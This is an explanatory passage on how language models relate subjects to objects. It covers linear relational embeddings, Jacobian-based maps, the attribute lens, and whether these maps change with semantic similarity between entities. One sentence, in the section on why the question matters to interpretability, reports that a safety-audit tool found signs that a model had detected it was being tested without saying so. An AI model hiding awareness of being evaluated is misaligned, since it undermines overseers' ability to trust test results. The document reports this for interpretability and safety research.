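# How language models relate a subject to an object, and whether this changes with similarity of meaning

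## What it means for a language model to relate a subject to an object

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given the words "A banana is coloured", a good model puts a high probability on "yellow". To do this, it has to connect a thing (the banana), a question about the thing (its colour) and an answer (yellow). Researchers write such a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object: (banana, has colour, yellow). Many triplets can share one relation, so (coal, has colour, black) has the same relation as the banana triplet. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, collected 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, from the colours of fruit to the instruments that musicians play, and several later studies build on their data or their method.

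Those studies disagree about whether a model gets from subject to object in the same way for every subject of a relation. Tracing how a model processes the banana example helps show what "the same way" could mean.

### From the prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers with the same design. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list has about 50,000 entries for GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters that is used throughout this research. Its tokenizer splits rare names into pieces, so "Pietro Mennea" becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea.

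Each token starts out as a list of numbers that encodes little more than which token it is. Every layer then adds something to the list. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which copies information only from earlier positions in the text. The term $m$ comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. At the position of "banana", the model can't use "is coloured", which comes later, so whatever it adds to the hidden state there has to work for any question that might follow.

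As a language model processes a subject, it adds a lot of related information to the subject's hidden state, which researchers call enrichment. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, took the hidden state at a subject's last token in GPT-2 and GPT-J and converted it into scores over the vocabulary, as if it were already the final state. They then checked how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the average of a subject's raw token vectors, the share was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. In the upper layers, it was close to 50%. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens at layer 22 included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The conversion is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the increase is large.

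In GPT-2, most of the enrichment comes from the early MLPs. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP contributions over ten consecutive early layers, the share of subject-related tokens fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they zeroed attention. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in models based on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. So "enrichment" is best used to mean the change in the subject's hidden state, whichever component causes it.

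The model makes its prediction at the last position, "coloured", so the answer has to reach that position. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to selected earlier ones and measured the probability of the right answer. Blocking the relation's words lowered it by 35–45%, while blocking the subject's words lowered it by up to 60% and mattered in later layers. On their account, the relation reaches the last position first, and that position then acts as a query that extracts one attribute from the enriched subject. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the eventual answer was the top token in an attention layer's output. In those cases the answer had ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own hidden state, so attention did more than pass along a finished answer.

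*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, that attend to the relation's words. These heads raise the scores of every attribute that suits the relation, almost regardless of the subject. For the banana, they would raise the scores of colours in general, and other components would select yellow. Preliminary results suggest that the heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

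In the final step, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state at "coloured" by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

### Affine maps and Jacobians

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector: $f(s) = Ws + b$. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8, add 32) is a one-number example. Papers in this field usually call affine maps "linear", although a strictly linear map has no constant. If a relation works as an affine map, $s$ is the subject's hidden state, and $b$ would contain any push towards colours that is the same for every subject.

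The Jacobian is the slope of a function with several inputs and outputs. It is a matrix, and each entry gives the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly. Take the function $g(x, y) = (xy,\; x + y)$. Its Jacobian at two different points is

$$J(2,3) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(5,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At (2, 3), raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the product $xy$ by 0.03. At (5, 1), the same increase raises it by only 0.01. The slope in $x$ differs between the two points because the effect of each input on a product depends on the other input. Statisticians call this an interaction. The sum $x + y$ has no interaction, and its slope in each input is 1 everywhere.

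An affine map has the same Jacobian, $W$, at every point. Any other smooth function has a Jacobian that varies from place to place, but close to a chosen point $s_0$ an affine map still describes it well:

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s_0)(s - s_0)$$

This is the local map at $s_0$. Further away it may be badly wrong.

### What may be fixed and what may vary

In the banana example, $F$ is the computation from the subject's hidden state at some middle layer to the final hidden state at the last position, with the rest of the prompt held constant. The weights inside $F$ are the same for every subject, but the weights in $g$ were also fixed, in a sense, and its slopes still changed. The local map, which describes what the model does near a particular subject, may therefore be the same for every subject or vary between them.

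The claim that a relation is linear is interesting only when the same linear map works for many subjects, because the existence of a linear description for a single input means little. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, took open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters and froze their nonlinear parts at the values they take for one prompt. The resulting matrices reproduced the model's output for that prompt with a relative error of around one in a million, but new matrices have to be computed for every prompt. Unlike ordinary Jacobians, these matrices do not describe how the output changes for nearby inputs.

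Suppose we compute the local map for "has colour" at banana, lemon and coal. If the model uses one fixed operation, the three maps agree up to noise, and a single $W$ and $b$ can replace them all. If the operation changes gradually with meaning, the map at banana is closer to the map at lemon than to the map at coal. The maps may also differ in ways unrelated to meaning.

A fixed map still gives different answers for different subjects. Banana and coal have different hidden states, so the same $W$ and $b$ map banana to yellow and coal to black. The disagreement is about the rule that produces the answer, not about whether the answer depends on the subject.

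Researchers estimate an affine map, which they call a linear relational embedding (LRE), from a few subjects and test it on others. Comparing the matrices entry by entry would be a poor test, because two matrices can differ a great deal along directions in which no two subjects ever differ. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, each vector has 3,072 numbers, so a matrix from one vector to another has over nine million entries. The estimated map is an average. For example, in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) average the Jacobians at eight reference subjects. This average can be computed whether or not the eight local maps agree, so the evidence comes from how well the averaged map works on subjects that weren't used to estimate it.

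### Which things are similar to which

If the map changes with meaning, it matters which meanings one compares. One can compare the subject and object of a single triplet, which are unalike in some relations, such as banana and yellow, and very alike in others, such as "walk" and its past tense "walked", or a word and its synonym. One can also compare the subjects of different triplets under the same relation, such as banana and lemon. Finally, one can compare two relations. For example, the collection of Hernandez and colleagues has one relation for the colour of a fruit's outside and another for the colour of its inside, which raises the question of whether a model handles both with much the same map. Christ, Csiszárik, Becsó and Varga, whose research appears in the Rényi Institute's *Our work on how LLMs store relations selected as NeurIPS Spotlight paper*, study whole collections of relations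 together, so their work is relevant to comparing relations.

McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025) report in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models* that generalisation improves with the semantic similarity of entities across triplets, such as banana and lemon. This is the main finding in favour of a changing map. It is easy to misread in an earlier abstract of the same work, *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear*, which mentions only "the semantic similarity of the entities being bound". A triplet binds banana and yellow, so the phrase seems to refer to those two, but the 2025 version adds "across triplets".

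Semantic similarity is different from association. A cup and a mug are similar because they belong to the same category, and one word can replace the other in most sentences. A dog and a leash are associated because they appear in the same scenes, where they play different parts. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, where coffee and beer are similar, and coffee and mug are associated. Opposites are a problem for any measure of similarity that relies on context, since "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences. The claim that the map follows similarity of meaning gives a reason to expect the same colour map for banana and plantain, but no reason to expect it for banana and monkey, even though those two often appear together.

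The usual way to put a number on closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 because they point the same way, and their lengths don't affect the score. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) score 0.8, and two vectors at right angles score 0.

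Cosine similarity is a convenient but weak stand-in for human judgement. Xiao and colleagues compared it with people's ratings of 659 word pairs. With vectors from BERT, an older language model, its rank correlation was 0.23 with rated similarity and 0.24 with rated association, so it tracked both about equally. With a recent OpenAI embedding model, the figures were 0.35 and 0.18. A measure that uses WordNet, a hand-built database of word categories, reached 0.62 for similarity. The BERT and OpenAI vectors represented single words out of context, and hidden states from a model processing text may match human ratings better. Zhang and Willits propose that language models represent co-occurrence in their input-output mapping and similarity in their internal states, and found support for this in four architectures, including GPT-2. Still, if a study measures "semantic similarity" only with cosines,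 the effect it finds could be partly an effect of association.

### Why the answer matters to interpretability

Many interpretability researchers assume that a network's hidden state is a weighted sum of feature vectors, one for each concept present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), a survey of alternatives, points out that a sum has no order, so a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck would have the same vector. The paper uses the term relational composition for any method a network uses to distinguish such cases. One candidate is to multiply each part by its own matrix before adding, $r = Ax + By$, so that swapping $x$ and $y$ changes the result. Another is the linear relational embedding, in which a relation holds between two token vectors when $t_i \approx At_j + b$, where $A$ and $b$ depend only on the relation.

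The survey also describes problems that arise when researchers ignore composition. If a network stores a feature $v$ about the current word and $Av$ for the same feature of the previous word, a search for features will return two vectors for one concept. A probe that detects toxic text using one of these vectors may be useless for making the model less toxic, because the output depends more on the other. Other relational information may not appear as a meaningful vector.

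Several groups have since looked for such mechanisms in trained networks, often using facts supplied in the prompt. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* studies a two-layer network that retrieves facts of the form "Alice lives in Paris", and finds that the first layer labels each fact with something close to the sum of an entity part and a relation part. *Order by Scale* presents evidence from a similarly simplified transformer that relative magnitude can encode order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, model the hidden state for a short sentence as a set of words, each bound to a grammatical role, and account for over 60% of the variance in three large language models. These results don't settle how a model relates a banana to its colour, which is not in the prompt and has to come from the weights.

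For recalled facts, it matters in practice whether a map estimated from a few examples can be trusted on new ones. Hernandez and colleagues assumed that it can when they built the attribute lens, which applies a relation's affine map to a hidden state and decodes the result into words to show what the state encodes about, say, a country's capital. They tested it on 11,891 prompts designed to make GPT-J produce a falsehood, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. The model's own top prediction was true 2% of the time, while the lens's top token was true 54% of the time. A related tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts, because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a model's general dispositions with how it uses a concept in that context. In safety audits, this tool has revealed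 signs that a model had detected that it was being tested, even when its output did not mention it.

Both tools replace many local maps with one average. If the maps for a relation change with the subject's meaning, an attribute lens estimated from eight fruits might work on a ninth but give wrong results for a fire engine. The user would have no warning, because the lens returns a ranked list of tokens for any vector.

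## The view that each relation is one fixed linear map

The simplest proposal is that a relation is a single affine map, with the same $W$ and $b$ for every subject, whether bananas, coal or fire engines. The idea is older than transformers and comes from a system designed to represent relations as matrices.

### Relations as matrices

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents each concept as a short vector and each relation as a matrix. A relation is applied to a concept by multiplying the concept's vector by the relation's matrix. Paccanaro and Hinton's program learned the vectors and matrices from a list of triplets.

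One of their test problems was arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9 with wraparound, so that 9 + 3 = 2. A person could solve it by placing the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and treating each operation as a rotation. For example, 4 is at 144 degrees, and "+3" rotates it by 108 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. Given 70 of the 90 possible triplets, the program found an equivalent circle, with the digits in a different order, and completed all 90 correctly.

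The program couldn't simply minimise the distance between $Rs$, the relation's matrix times the subject, and the right answer $o$. It could have got that distance to zero by shrinking every vector to nothing. For each triplet, it instead maximised

$$\log \frac{e^{-\lVert Rs - o\rVert^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert Rs - v_i\rVert^2}}$$

where $v_i$ runs over all the concepts. This rewards the matrix for landing closer to the right answer than to any other.

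A harder problem used two family trees with 24 people and 112 triplets such as (Colin, has aunt, Jennifer). With vectors of only three numbers, the program correctly completed 12 triplets left out of its training data. It identified both of Colin's aunts even when the training data contained neither fact. An earlier network of Hinton's typically made one or two errors when only four triplets were left out.

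The program could also handle new subjects. In a version with the numbers 1 to 15 and no wraparound, Paccanaro and Hinton removed every triplet that contained 10. The other numbers formed a spiral with a gap where 10 should have been. When they added back the single triplet (10, +1, 11), the program placed 10 in the gap, and the existing matrices then gave the right answer to every other sum involving 10. The main attraction of a fixed map is that once the system has learned a relation, it only needs to find a position for each new subject.

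On data from a real family of 49 people, most of the program's errors on unseen triplets came from the relation "brother of". The program treated this relation as "son of the parents of", so it could count a man as his own brother. Paccanaro and Hinton attributed this to the lack of any mechanism for variable binding, which the program would need to keep track of the person in the question.

In this system, training adjusted the vectors until linear maps fitted them. A language model instead learns its vectors by predicting text, and many nonlinear layers separate the subject from the answer, so there was no strong reason to expect fixed linear maps inside it.

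### Extracting a map from a language model

Hernandez and colleagues looked for them anyway. Given a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", they read off two hidden states: $s$, at the last token of the subject in a middle layer, and $o$, at the last position after the final layer. With $F$ again standing for the computation in between, the local map at a subject $s_0$ splits into a matrix and a constant:

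$$F(s) \approx Ws + b, \qquad W = J(s_0), \qquad b = F(s_0) - J(s_0)\,s_0$$

They computed a matrix and a constant for each of eight reference subjects, then averaged the matrices and averaged the constants. The prompt for each subject also included the other seven with their answers, to show the model what kind of answer to give.

The averaging relies on an explicit assumption that $F(s) = Ws + b + \varepsilon(s)$, where the error $\varepsilon$ and its slope both average to zero over the subjects. If so, the deviations at individual subjects are noise and the mean is a fair estimate. If the slopes differ systematically between, say, fruits and vehicles, the mean blends two different maps and depends on how many of the eight subjects came from each group.

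Using Jacobians has an advantage over fitting a line through the data. In GPT-J, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, but eight subjects differ in at most seven directions, so a regression on eight pairs of $s$ and $o$ can't estimate the slope in the rest. A Jacobian contains the slope in all 4,096 directions, even at a single subject. A map estimated from the Jacobians at eight fruits therefore also predicts how the model would represent the object for a fire engine, though that prediction may be wrong.

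The raw average has a flaw, which Hernandez and colleagues trace to layer normalisation. A transformer rescales each hidden state to a standard size before its components read it, and does so again before decoding the final state into words. If a hidden state doubled in length, those components would read the same thing as before. So a Jacobian can get the direction of a change right and its size wrong. When they compared the model's actual change between two subjects with the change that $W$ predicted, the actual change was about 2.5 times as large for the sports that athletes play and 4.2 times as large for capital cities. They corrected for this with a constant $\beta$:

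$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

Without the correction, the part of the output that depends on the subject is too small relative to the constant, and the outputs for different subjects are too close together. For GPT-J, they set $\beta$ to 2.25 for every relation. They scored each map by its faithfulness, the share of test subjects for which its top token matches the full model's. Average faithfulness was 17% with $\beta = 0$, which leaves only the constant and gives every subject the same answer. It rose to 43% with $\beta = 1$ and 59% with $\beta = 2.25$.

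The need for $\beta$ is a small piece of evidence against strict linearity. If $F$ were affine, the ratio of actual to predicted change would be 1. A ratio of 4 means the slope is steeper somewhere between the two subjects than at typical subjects. A single value of $\beta$ can correct for this in all relations only if the ratio is similar across them, and the published ratios range from 2.5 to 4.3.

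The layer that supplies $s$ also matters, and they chose it separately for each relation. In GPT-J, the choices ranged from the raw token vector, for the gender of a first name, to layer 11, for a superhero's arch-enemy. For the sport that an athlete plays, the map works when $s$ comes from about layer 7 to layer 17, but faithfulness drops sharply after that. They hypothesize that late layers overwrite facts about the athlete with information for predicting the next word, which in the prompt is "plays". When they removed the relation's words, so that the sport came directly after the name, faithfulness kept improving in the late layers, as the hypothesis implies.

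### A small example

Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that "plays the instrument" were exactly the map

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the first number of the output be the score for "trumpet" and the second the score for "guitar". If the hidden state for Miles Davis is $(2,\ 0.5)$, the map sends it to $(2.5,\ 1)$, which decodes as "trumpet". If the hidden state for Cat Stevens is $(0.5,\ 1.5)$, the map sends it to $(1,\ 3)$, which decodes as "guitar". The map is faithful for both subjects if the full model also outputs "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens.

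A map could be faithful just because it picks up something that correlates with the answer. To check whether the model's own computation depends on the directions in the map, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. They asked what change to the subject would turn trumpet into guitar. The constant cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

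Adding this to the vector for Miles Davis gives $(0.5,\ 1.5)$, the vector for Cat Stevens. In the real experiment, the researchers replaced the original state with the edited one, let the remaining layers run as usual, and counted the edit as a success if the new object became the model's top prediction.

A $W$ from an actual language model is hard to invert. Our example $W$ doubles the second number, so its inverse halves it. If $W$ multiplied that number by 0.01 instead, the inverse would multiply it by 100, along with any error in $o' - o$. Actual matrices shrink many directions almost to zero, so the researchers inverted $W$ only along the directions where it has the largest effect, using between 17 and 243 of them depending on the relation.

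Both tests are fairly easy to pass with the wrong matrix. If we replace $W$ with the identity matrix, which is wrong by a factor of two in one direction, Miles Davis goes to $(2.5,\ 0.5)$ and Cat Stevens to $(1,\ 1.5)$, so the wrong map still gives trumpet and guitar. The edit computed from the identity matrix is $(-1.5,\ 2)$, which takes Miles Davis to $(0.5,\ 2.5)$. The true map sends that point to $(1,\ 5)$, so the model would still answer guitar. High scores therefore show that one map gives the right answers for many subjects, but they are weaker evidence that the local maps at those subjects are the same matrix.

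### What Hernandez and colleagues found

The collection has 26 factual relations, which account for most of the facts, and 21 others that cover common sense, language and social biases (such as the gender people associate with an occupation). The tests used only facts that the model completed correctly, about 5,500 for GPT-J. For each relation, the researchers ran 24 trials with different reference subjects.

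In all four categories of relation, the LRE was more faithful than simpler ways of getting from $s$ to $o$. The alternatives tested were decoding $s$ directly, adding a constant vector to it, fitting a linear regression to eight examples, and applying the Jacobian method to the subject's raw token vector. The poor results from raw token vectors show that the map relies on enrichment.

The scores varied enormously between relations:

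| Relation (GPT-J) | Different objects | Faithfulness | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Fruit to outside colour | 9 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Fruit to inside colour | 6 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
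| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Hernandez and colleagues report good maps for 48% of the relations. That figure corresponds to a threshold of 60% faithfulness, which 22 of the 46 relations in their detailed results pass. At a threshold of 50%, 31 would pass.

The capital cities are the best evidence for a fixed map. Each country has a different capital, so the right answer for a test country is never among the answers for the eight reference countries. A map that only produced a few common answers would score close to zero, but this one gives the model's answer 88% of the time. The gender relations are weaker evidence because they have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right. The researchers also compared only the first token of each answer, which inflates the scores for relations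 such as a person's university, where many answers start with "University of".

Several other results fit the view. Maps estimated from prompts full of examples worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject, so they work even when nothing before the subject indicates which question will follow. The wording of the relation also made little difference. Maps estimated from four phrasings of the question about capitals scored between 84% and 87%. Edits to the subject's hidden state succeeded 81% of the time on average. Across layers, they worked about as well as replacing that hidden state with one from a subject that has the desired object, which is roughly the best that any edit of this kind could do.

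Relations with faithful maps also tended to have successful edits, with a correlation of 0.84. However, the researchers chose $\beta$ to make the two measures agree, so the correlation is weaker evidence of a link than it would otherwise be.

Relations that are linear in one model also tend to be linear in others. The scores for GPT-J correlated at 0.85 with those for GPT-2-XL and at 0.71 with those for LLaMA-13B, a larger model.

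Linear maps fail just as consistently on some relations, and they do worst when the answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J named the right CEO for 69 companies, but no linear method, at any layer, matched the model on more than 6% of them. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for the model to encode linearly in a single hidden state, so it uses a more complex procedure, possibly spread over several layers. The number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation, since the relation between an adjective and its superlative has 79 different objects and a faithfulness of 93%, while the relation between a landmark and its continent has 5 objects and a faithfulness of only 56%.

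The researchers who found the linear maps don't believe that every relation is one. They describe linear decoding as one strategy that models use for some relations, and warn that facts that look alike may be stored and retrieved in very different ways.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, again with eight examples per relation, and got a mean of 0.41 over the 47 relations, compared with 0.59 in the original. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later paper scored each map against the true object instead of the model's own answer.

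### Running the map backwards to find concepts

If a relation really is an affine map, its inverse should tell us where in the subject's hidden state the model keeps the answer. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used this to find a direction for each pair of a relation and an object, such as "located in the country of France". They took the hidden state for "France", applied the inverse map,

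$$v = W^{\dagger}(o - b)$$

and scaled the result to length 1. Here $W^{\dagger}$ is the inverse along the strongest directions only. To classify a city, they checked which country's direction had the largest dot product with the city's hidden state.

On Llama 2 7B, this method picked the right object 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier trained on the same kind of hidden states. Swapping one direction for another also changed the model's preferred answer more often than it did with the support vector machine's directions (78% against 69%). On GPT-J, the advantage in classification was mostly not statistically significant, but the advantage in edits was. This is decent evidence that $W$ captures directions the model uses, since the directions from a classifier trained only to separate the examples were less effective. The best results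 came from keeping about 200 of the 4,096 directions, so most of the matrix is not useful here.

One result from Chanin and colleagues seems hard to reconcile with a fixed map. When they estimated the map from a single reference subject, accuracy was 69% if that subject's object differed from the one they were looking for, and only 31% if it was the same. If all local maps agree, the choice of reference subject shouldn't matter. They could not explain the gap but suspected that a different object has a regularising effect.

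The gap may have a simpler cause, because the formula could produce it even if $W$ were the same everywhere. Suppose the only reference subject is Paris and the target is France. The constant is then $b = o - Ws$, with both $s$ and $o$ taken from Paris, so $v = W^{\dagger}Ws$. This is a filtered copy of the hidden state for Paris, and nothing in it separates France from other countries. If the reference is a Chinese city instead, the formula also contains the difference between France and China.

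### An exact definition and a different test

"Approximately linear for about half the relations" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, give an exact definition. Write $f(s)$ for the final hidden state after a text $s$, and $f(s \frown q)$ for the final hidden state after the same text followed by a question $q$. A model represents the question linearly if there are a matrix $A_q$ and a vector $a_q$ such that, for every text $s$,

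$$P f(s \frown q) = P\,(A_q f(s) + a_q)$$

where $P$ keeps only the directions that affect the scores of the relevant answers. In the banana example, the log-odds of "yellow" against "black" after "banana is coloured" would be an affine function of the hidden state after "banana" alone.

In the strictest form of the fixed-map view, $A_q$ and $a_q$ may depend on the question, but they must work for every possible text, including random strings of characters.

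Marconato and colleagues also prove a theorem about models whose next-token probabilities match in every context. Under certain conditions on the relevant directions, either all such models represent a question linearly or none does. Whether a model represents the question linearly would then depend only on its output probabilities. This might help explain why the same relations are linear in both GPT-J and GPT-2-XL. But two real models never have identical probabilities, and the theorem doesn't imply that any model represents a question linearly.

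Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested an approximate version of the definition without using Jacobians. Their subjects were whole sentences, and their questions asked for the sentence's language, its tense, whether it stated a fact or an opinion, and whether it was true. For each sentence, they recorded the model's probabilities for the permitted answers, such as "past", "present" and "future". They then trained a linear probe to reproduce those probabilities from the hidden state for the sentence alone:

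$$\hat p(y \mid s) = \frac{e^{w_y \cdot f(s) + b_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{w_{y'} \cdot f(s) + b_{y'}}}$$

The training minimised the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\hat p(y)}$$

Suppose the model gives past, present and future the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. A probe that gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 0.04, while one that gives each tense a third has a divergence of about 0.7. The KL divergence is a stricter test than faithfulness, which would count the first probe as perfect because its top answer matches the model's.

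The researchers ran the probe on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives results on held-out sentences at a middle layer. Agreement is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the probe's top answer matches the model's. The figures in brackets come from a control in which they shuffled the hidden states between sentences before training.

| Question | Possible answers | Llama: agreement | Llama: KL | Gemma: agreement | Gemma: KL |
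|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.98 | 0.06 (2.04) | 0.62 | 2.19 (6.16) |
| Tense | 3 | 0.95 | 0.02 (0.57) | 0.95 | 0.23 (1.70) |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 (0.49) | 0.50 | 0.26 (0.16) |
| Truth | 2 | 0.94 | 0.04 (0.49) | 0.90 | 0.42 (0.82) |

For Llama, a linear probe comes close to the model's full probabilities on all four questions, even on facts and opinions, where Llama's own answers are poor. The probe reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, as a test of the model's rule should. Gemma is much less linear. On tense, the probe nearly always predicts Gemma's top answer but does worse on the probabilities. On facts and opinions, Gemma gives almost the same answer to every sentence, so that row provides little evidence about linearity.

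The probe's performance also varied by layer. In Llama, it did well on language and tense from the early layers on, while its scores for opinion and truth peaked in the middle layers. Changing the wording of the requested answer between "true or false", "valid or invalid" and "yes or no" hardly changed the result in Llama, but changed it considerably in Gemma's early layers. When the researchers asked Llama in Italian instead of English what language a sentence was in, agreement fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

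Valer and colleagues also ran the Jacobian method on the same questions, and it came close to the probe only for truth. On tense in Gemma, it reached an agreement of 0.48, compared with 0.95 for the probe. A relation may therefore fail the earlier test of Hernandez and colleagues and still be linear. The comparison is uneven, though. The probe learned from thousands of sentences and the Jacobian map from five, and the two methods needed different prompts. The probe also had an easier task, because it only had to score 2 to 20 possible answers. Nobody has shown that it would succeed on a relation like company CEO, which has hundreds. Because Valer and colleagues didn't edit any hidden states, their results don't show that the model uses the directions the probe finds.

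### What the view predicts for new kinds of subject

In all of these experiments, the subjects used to test the map came from the same pool as those used to estimate it: other countries, other fruits, or other sentences from the same dataset. A fixed map should also work for subjects outside that pool.

Christ and colleagues come closest to testing this. They applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation, and several maps scored above 0.7 on a relation they had not been fitted to. The relations about gender overlapped in this way, although their subjects included occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics. This gives some support to a fixed map, but a map can easily score well when there are only two possible answers. Some of the overlap is also accidental. The map for a word's first letter did well on superlatives, probably because "biggest"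 often starts with the same token as "big".

A fixed map also gives some answer for subjects that don't exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The right response was to decline, but when asked for the country of the non-existent Tedoso Hall, for example, a model answered "United States". They also fitted an affine map for each relation to real subjects and, as a measure of linearity, calculated how much closer the map brought the subject's vector to the direction of the object's. The models made up answers more often for more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

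One would expect this if the models apply the same map to every subject, but also if countries are easier to guess than CEOs. Lu and colleagues ran controls for ease of guessing that don't fully separate the two explanations, and they didn't check whether the fitted maps produce the answers that the models invented. Models can guess without a linear map. Chanin and colleagues note that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any made-up person called Eastwood, and fatherhood is one of the least linear relations in the collection.

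For real subjects, the strict version of the view makes a sharp prediction. Estimate the colour map from eight fruits, and it should match the model as often on vehicles as on other fruits, as long as the model knows the colours. In practice, the estimate $\hat W$ contains errors, and the resulting error in the output, compared with that at a typical reference subject $\bar s$, is

$$(\hat W - W)(s - \bar s)$$

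The error from estimating the map tends to grow as the subject's hidden state gets further from those of the reference subjects. A map estimated from fruits could therefore be less faithful on vehicles even if the relation is one fixed map. But this loss should shrink as one adds more fruits to the estimate, and it should depend on the distance between hidden states, whether or not that distance reflects a difference in meaning.

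## The view that the map changes with the meaning of the entities

A colour map estimated from fruits might do worse on vehicles because the estimate is imperfect, or because the model relates vehicles to their colours differently. McCoy and colleagues argue that GPT-J's way of relating two things varies with their meaning.

### What McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya report

They start from the finding that LREs in GPT-J work on many new subjects of a relation but fail on many others. They looked at attributive triplets, in which the object is a property of the subject, and report that two factors explain the failures. Facts that the model retrieves accurately generalise better than facts it retrieves wrongly or with low confidence. Generalisation also improves when the entities in different triplets are closer in meaning. On this account, a colour map estimated from bananas and lemons should work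 well on limes, less well on carrots and worse still on fire engines.

McCoy and colleagues conclude from the effect of similarity that relational generalisation is "non-linearly dependent on component meanings rather than being purely invariant". They connect this to how people interpret an adjective differently depending on its noun.

The two published abstracts of this work give the direction of both effects but not their size, and they don't state how many relations the researchers tested or how they measured similarity. A fruit map could lose either two points of faithfulness or sixty on vehicles and still fit the abstracts. A two-point loss would hardly matter to someone using an attribute lens, but a sixty-point loss would make the lens useless outside the category it came from.

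The effect of accuracy could arise even if the map were the same everywhere. If GPT-J scores "yellow" at 9.0 and "green" at 8.9 for some obscure fruit, a tiny error in the map is enough to change the top answer. If "green" scores only 4.0, the error has to be fifty times as large. The two factors may also overlap, because an unusual subject tends to be both unlike the reference subjects and rare in the training text.

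*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that LREs tend to be better for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, and for relations on which the model is more accurate. Yet maps fitted to examples that the model got wrong worked as well as maps fitted only to correct ones, so a fact the model knows badly can still be useful for estimating the map. Accuracy probably matters more at the test subject, where an answer with a narrow lead is easy to overturn.

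### A fixed function with a changing slope

A single curved function has a different local map at each point, so the map can change between subjects even if the model uses the same procedure for all of them.

Take a hidden state with a single number, and let

$$F(s) = s + 0.25s^2$$

The slope is $1 + 0.5s$, which is 1.5 at $s = 1$ and 2 at $s = 2$. A map estimated at $s = 1$ is the tangent there:

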